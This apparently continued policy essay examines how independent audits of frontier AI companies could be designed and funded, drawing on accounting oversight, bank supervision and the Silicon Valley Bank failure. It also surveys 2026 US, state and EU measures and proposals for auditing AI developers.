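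Payment could instead come from insurers, a fund run by a regulator, business customers or a levy on the industry. Insurers have a strong interest in measuring risk accurately. For AAL-3, the paper requires money from a source other than the audited company, but it does not choose among these options because there is little evidence on how well they work.

The best evidence on how to design audits comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire auditors to measure their emissions, and the auditors often reported false readings just under the legal limit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe an experiment there in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had a second team repeat some of the measurements.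 Later they also paid the auditors for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

The researchers changed several things at once, so nobody can tell how much of the effect was due to the payment alone. Measurements of smoke are also much easier to repeat than measurements of deception by an AI model. But the trial makes a strong case for taking the choice of auditor away from the company.

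In June 2026, Anthropic proposed something similar in *Advanced AI Framework*, a plan for federal law that it describes as a set of duties for developers together with investments in society's ability to withstand attacks (Anthropic, 2026). According to The Decoder, each developer would have to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to it, and a rating and assignment system would prevent "evaluator shopping". This would address the problem of developers choosing their own auditors, but developers would apparently still pay the evaluators.

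### Who inspects the auditors

The paper proposes a non-profit body that would set standards for AI auditors, accredit them, inspect their work and fine or expel those who audit badly. A government would approve the standards, but the body could pay its staff more than government salaries. To limit capture, its board would include many people from outside both the AI and auditing industries, and several governments could appoint members.

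The model for such an institution is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, had approved the company's misleading accounts while earning large consulting fees from it. The PCAOB inspects the biggest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years, reviewing a selection of their audits.

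| Year of inspection | Share of reviewed audits with a serious deficiency |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 29% |
| 2021 | 34% |
| 2022 | 40% |
| 2023 | 46% |
| 2024 | 39% |

A deficiency of this kind means the auditor had too little evidence for its opinion, not that the company's accounts were wrong. The PCAOB also selects many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Still, these are poor results for a profession that had been inspected for two decades.

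Inspection nevertheless seems to help. Some countries refused to let the PCAOB inspect local firms that audited companies listed in the US. In *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux compared these firms with those the PCAOB could inspect. He found that auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. An AI audit body should therefore be able to examine the evidence behind an audit, not only its published conclusion. The paper also suggests having a second auditor repeat some audits with the same access.

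Inspectors can be compromised too. In 2019 the audit firm KPMG agreed to pay $50 million after former partners used stolen lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect and staff altered some past audit work. Some of the information came from people who had moved from the PCAOB to KPMG. A frontier AI company that knew which logs an auditor would sample could similarly alter them before the audit.

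A competent audit can also miss a danger that it wasn't designed to assess. KPMG approved the accounts of Silicon Valley Bank two weeks before the bank failed in March 2023. Those accounts disclosed large losses on its bonds, but the audit judged whether they presented the bank's finances fairly, not whether the bank was safe. AI auditors face a similar limit if they only check whether a company follows its own safety policy. The paper acknowledges that existing rules contain few substantive standards that auditors could use instead.

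### Examiners inside banks

The proposed inspection body would have no power over AI companies. It could expel an auditor for missing a dangerous fault, but it couldn't make the company fix the fault. Bank supervision is a better model for getting faults fixed.

US law lets bank examiners look at all of a bank's affairs and question its staff under oath. Their agencies can order changes, impose fines and remove executives. At the largest banks, examiners work on site all year. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises about a thousand banks, employed roughly 3,500 people and spent more than $1 billion in 2023. Nearly all of that money came from fees that banks must pay, but banks can't choose their individual examiners.

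Close supervision seems to reduce risk at banks. In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser compared the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which get more attention from supervisors, with banks of similar size elsewhere. The closely watched banks made less risky loans and had steadier results, without growing more slowly or earning less.

Examiners can also grow too close to the people they oversee. In 2009, after the financial crisis, the New York Fed asked the finance professor David Beim to find out what its supervisors had missed. Staff told him that colleagues deferred to the banks and were reluctant to challenge them. Critics of embedding auditors in AI companies expect the same problem there. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, by Krywko, quotes the law professor Lilian Edwards, who called the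 arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, described auditors who enjoy the Friday drinks and then find it hard to criticise friends.

Chiodo also says that access to staff matters more than access to documents, so keeping auditors out of the building would be a poor solution. Supervisors can rotate instead, and US law bars senior examiners for one year from joining a bank they recently supervised. AI auditing has fewer people to rotate. The paper suggests that recent employees of AI companies could do narrow technical work on an audit but not lead it.

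The failure of Silicon Valley Bank shows that supervisors' power and access may not be enough to prevent a collapse. The bank's assets roughly tripled between 2019 and 2021. According to the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of its own supervision, supervisors had found serious weaknesses in how the bank prepared for a sudden loss of deposits. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. Supervisors began preparing an enforcement action in August 2022 but had not finished it seven months later, when depositors withdrew $42 billion in a day.

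The review blamed the bank's managers but also said that supervisors were slow to escalate. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before acting. An AI regulator would have even less time. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that developers release a major model about every 110 days, so a seven-month delay would cover about two releases. A fixed deadline for correcting each serious finding, with an automatic restriction if the company misses it, would protect the public better than another warning.

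### Who should read the findings

Silicon Valley Bank's depositors didn't know about the 31 warnings because US bank examinations are confidential. Bank examiners have a special reason for secrecy, since publishing a warning can cause a run on deposits. Publishing a warning about an AI model may help an attacker or a competitor, but it won't cause a run, so AI auditors can publish more than bank examiners do.

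The paper proposes giving the full report to the company's board and senior executives and, in some cases, to regulators. Other employees and relevant government bodies could get a lightly redacted version, and the company could publish a summary with the auditor's statement that the summary is fair. A regulator should always receive the full version, as regulators do with audits of platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act.

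Gomez and colleagues also propose an internal audit team that reports to the board instead of to the managers it examines. This team could follow up on findings after outside auditors leave. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that internal teams depend too much on the company to provide credible assurance by themselves, but internal and outside auditors could work well together.

### What the law provides so far

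US states can start gathering evidence before the full plan is in place. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes developers publish their safety plans and report certain serious incidents. Its strictest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue and models above a computing threshold, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) says the law relies on companies to design their own safety measures and gives government bodies ways to verify their claims. But the law doesn't require an outside audit, and companies only have to disclose how far they used outside evaluators. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have required yearly audits.

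California's SB 53 inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, and creates an office in the department that supervises the state's banks and insurers. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York already require safety frameworks and reports on models, and proposes adding regular risk reports and independent evaluation.

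| Measure | Outside checks | Force |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Disclosure of any outside evaluation | Fines |
| RAISE Act, New York | None required; a state office receives reports | Fines, from 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | Independent evaluation, with exceptions | Voluntary to sign |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Government review before release | Voluntary |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Internal and external audits | Voluntary |

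The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to requiring audits. Companies that sign it get a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act, but they must let independent evaluators assess their riskiest models before and after release. They may skip this if a model is similar enough to one already judged safe, or if they look for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The second exception is understandable in a small field, but a shortage of auditors then weakens the rule. As of January 2026, Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed, though the AI Office can still evaluate their models under its own powers.

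Some legislators have tried to create a market for licensed private verifiers. California's SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. The bill stalled in committee in 2025. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns against giving companies a broad shield in return for shallow audits. This risk is serious because verifiers competing for clients could offer the same protection for an easier inspection.

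President Trump signed an order on 2 June 2026 that set up a voluntary government review of the most capable AI models before release, according to PPC Land. He had revoked his predecessor's order on AI 17 months earlier. Senator Mark Warner welcomed the new policy but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled", as O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press.

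The order gives the government access for up to 30 days and states that it creates no licensing requirement. But ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result licensing in practice. The government can therefore already block a model, but there is no published standard for what companies must fix.

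In September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The signatories made no legally binding promise, but Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving the framework legal force.

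A mandatory review can be weak too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework that would require the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate each model before release. CAISI could not block the release, and if it missed a deadline, the developer could go ahead. The requirement's effectiveness would therefore depend on whether CAISI had enough staff to finish on time. A simple fix would be to extend the deadline whenever the developer delivers its records late.

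### Amodei's plan and the charge of protecting incumbents

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has asked Congress for much more. In June 2026 he wanted mandatory tests for risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for a law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes them:

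1. Companies would assess the risks each time they begin to train a frontier model or to use one internally, and would report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or testers they license would test the models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use through a defined administrative process.
3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators with "roughly employee-like access".
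4. A much more capable model could not help to build its successors until a waiting period had passed.
5. The law would moderate how fast the whole industry's capabilities advance.

The first three would fill the largest gaps in the current US arrangements. Evaluators would no longer need an invitation, and somebody could act on their findings. The waiting period might be 60 to 90 days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Anthropic says it already waits 14 days, but that would barely be enough time for outsiders to read the transcripts. The longer period would give them time for something like an AAL-1 audit.

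David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would make regulation serve the companies it governs. The charge has some basis, since the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on the same day (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). Some writers who favour regulation also support his objection. After Amodei's first essay, Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow (2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). Noah thought Trump was wrong to reject regulation but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI (2026, *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*).

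The objection is weakest against audits of large companies. A $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at SB 53's $500 million threshold, but 10% for a start-up with revenue of $10 million, so the choice of threshold matters. Congress faced this problem with the law that created the PCAOB, which required auditors to check listed companies' financial controls. Smaller companies complained about the cost, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted them. An AI law could exempt small developers until their models reached a dangerous level of ability.

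The objection is stronger against the fifth principle, because a limit on the industry's progress could keep today's leaders in front, especially if their own practices became the official standard. Congress could adopt the first three principles without the fifth. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs, told Stanton that Democrats would try to regulate AI after taking control of Congress in January, but that he expected Trump to veto any bill they passed.

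### Finding enough auditors

In January 2026 only a few hundred people worked full time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated that METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo 15 to 20. The UK's AI Security Institute was larger, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding.

That is probably enough for the lower levels. One team of ten at each of five leading companies would take 50 people. But four independent teams of ten at each company would take 200, which is most of the field. Chiodo wants an audit team to match the development team role for role, because nobody can properly audit work they don't understand, and the field is far too small for that.

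The paper proposes recruiting academics, including graduate students, and training them through a tiered accreditation scheme. Specialists could add qualifications in subjects such as biosecurity, and people without accreditation could do limited technical work. Accounting and security firms could contribute their experience in running audits and use AI specialists as subcontractors. One lead auditor would be responsible for the whole result, so that no serious fault would be missed because neither firm was responsible for finding it.

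Requiring too many audits too soon could lower their quality, as audit firms rushed to meet demand. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests using a government team instead for the first few years. With only about five laboratories to assess, such a team could be faster and more independent than a new private market. It could also start before anyone settles how private auditors should be paid. However, it would be more exposed to political pressure, and CAISI has far fewer resources than its British counterpart. The team would need a protected budget and salaries high enough to compete with the companies it examined.
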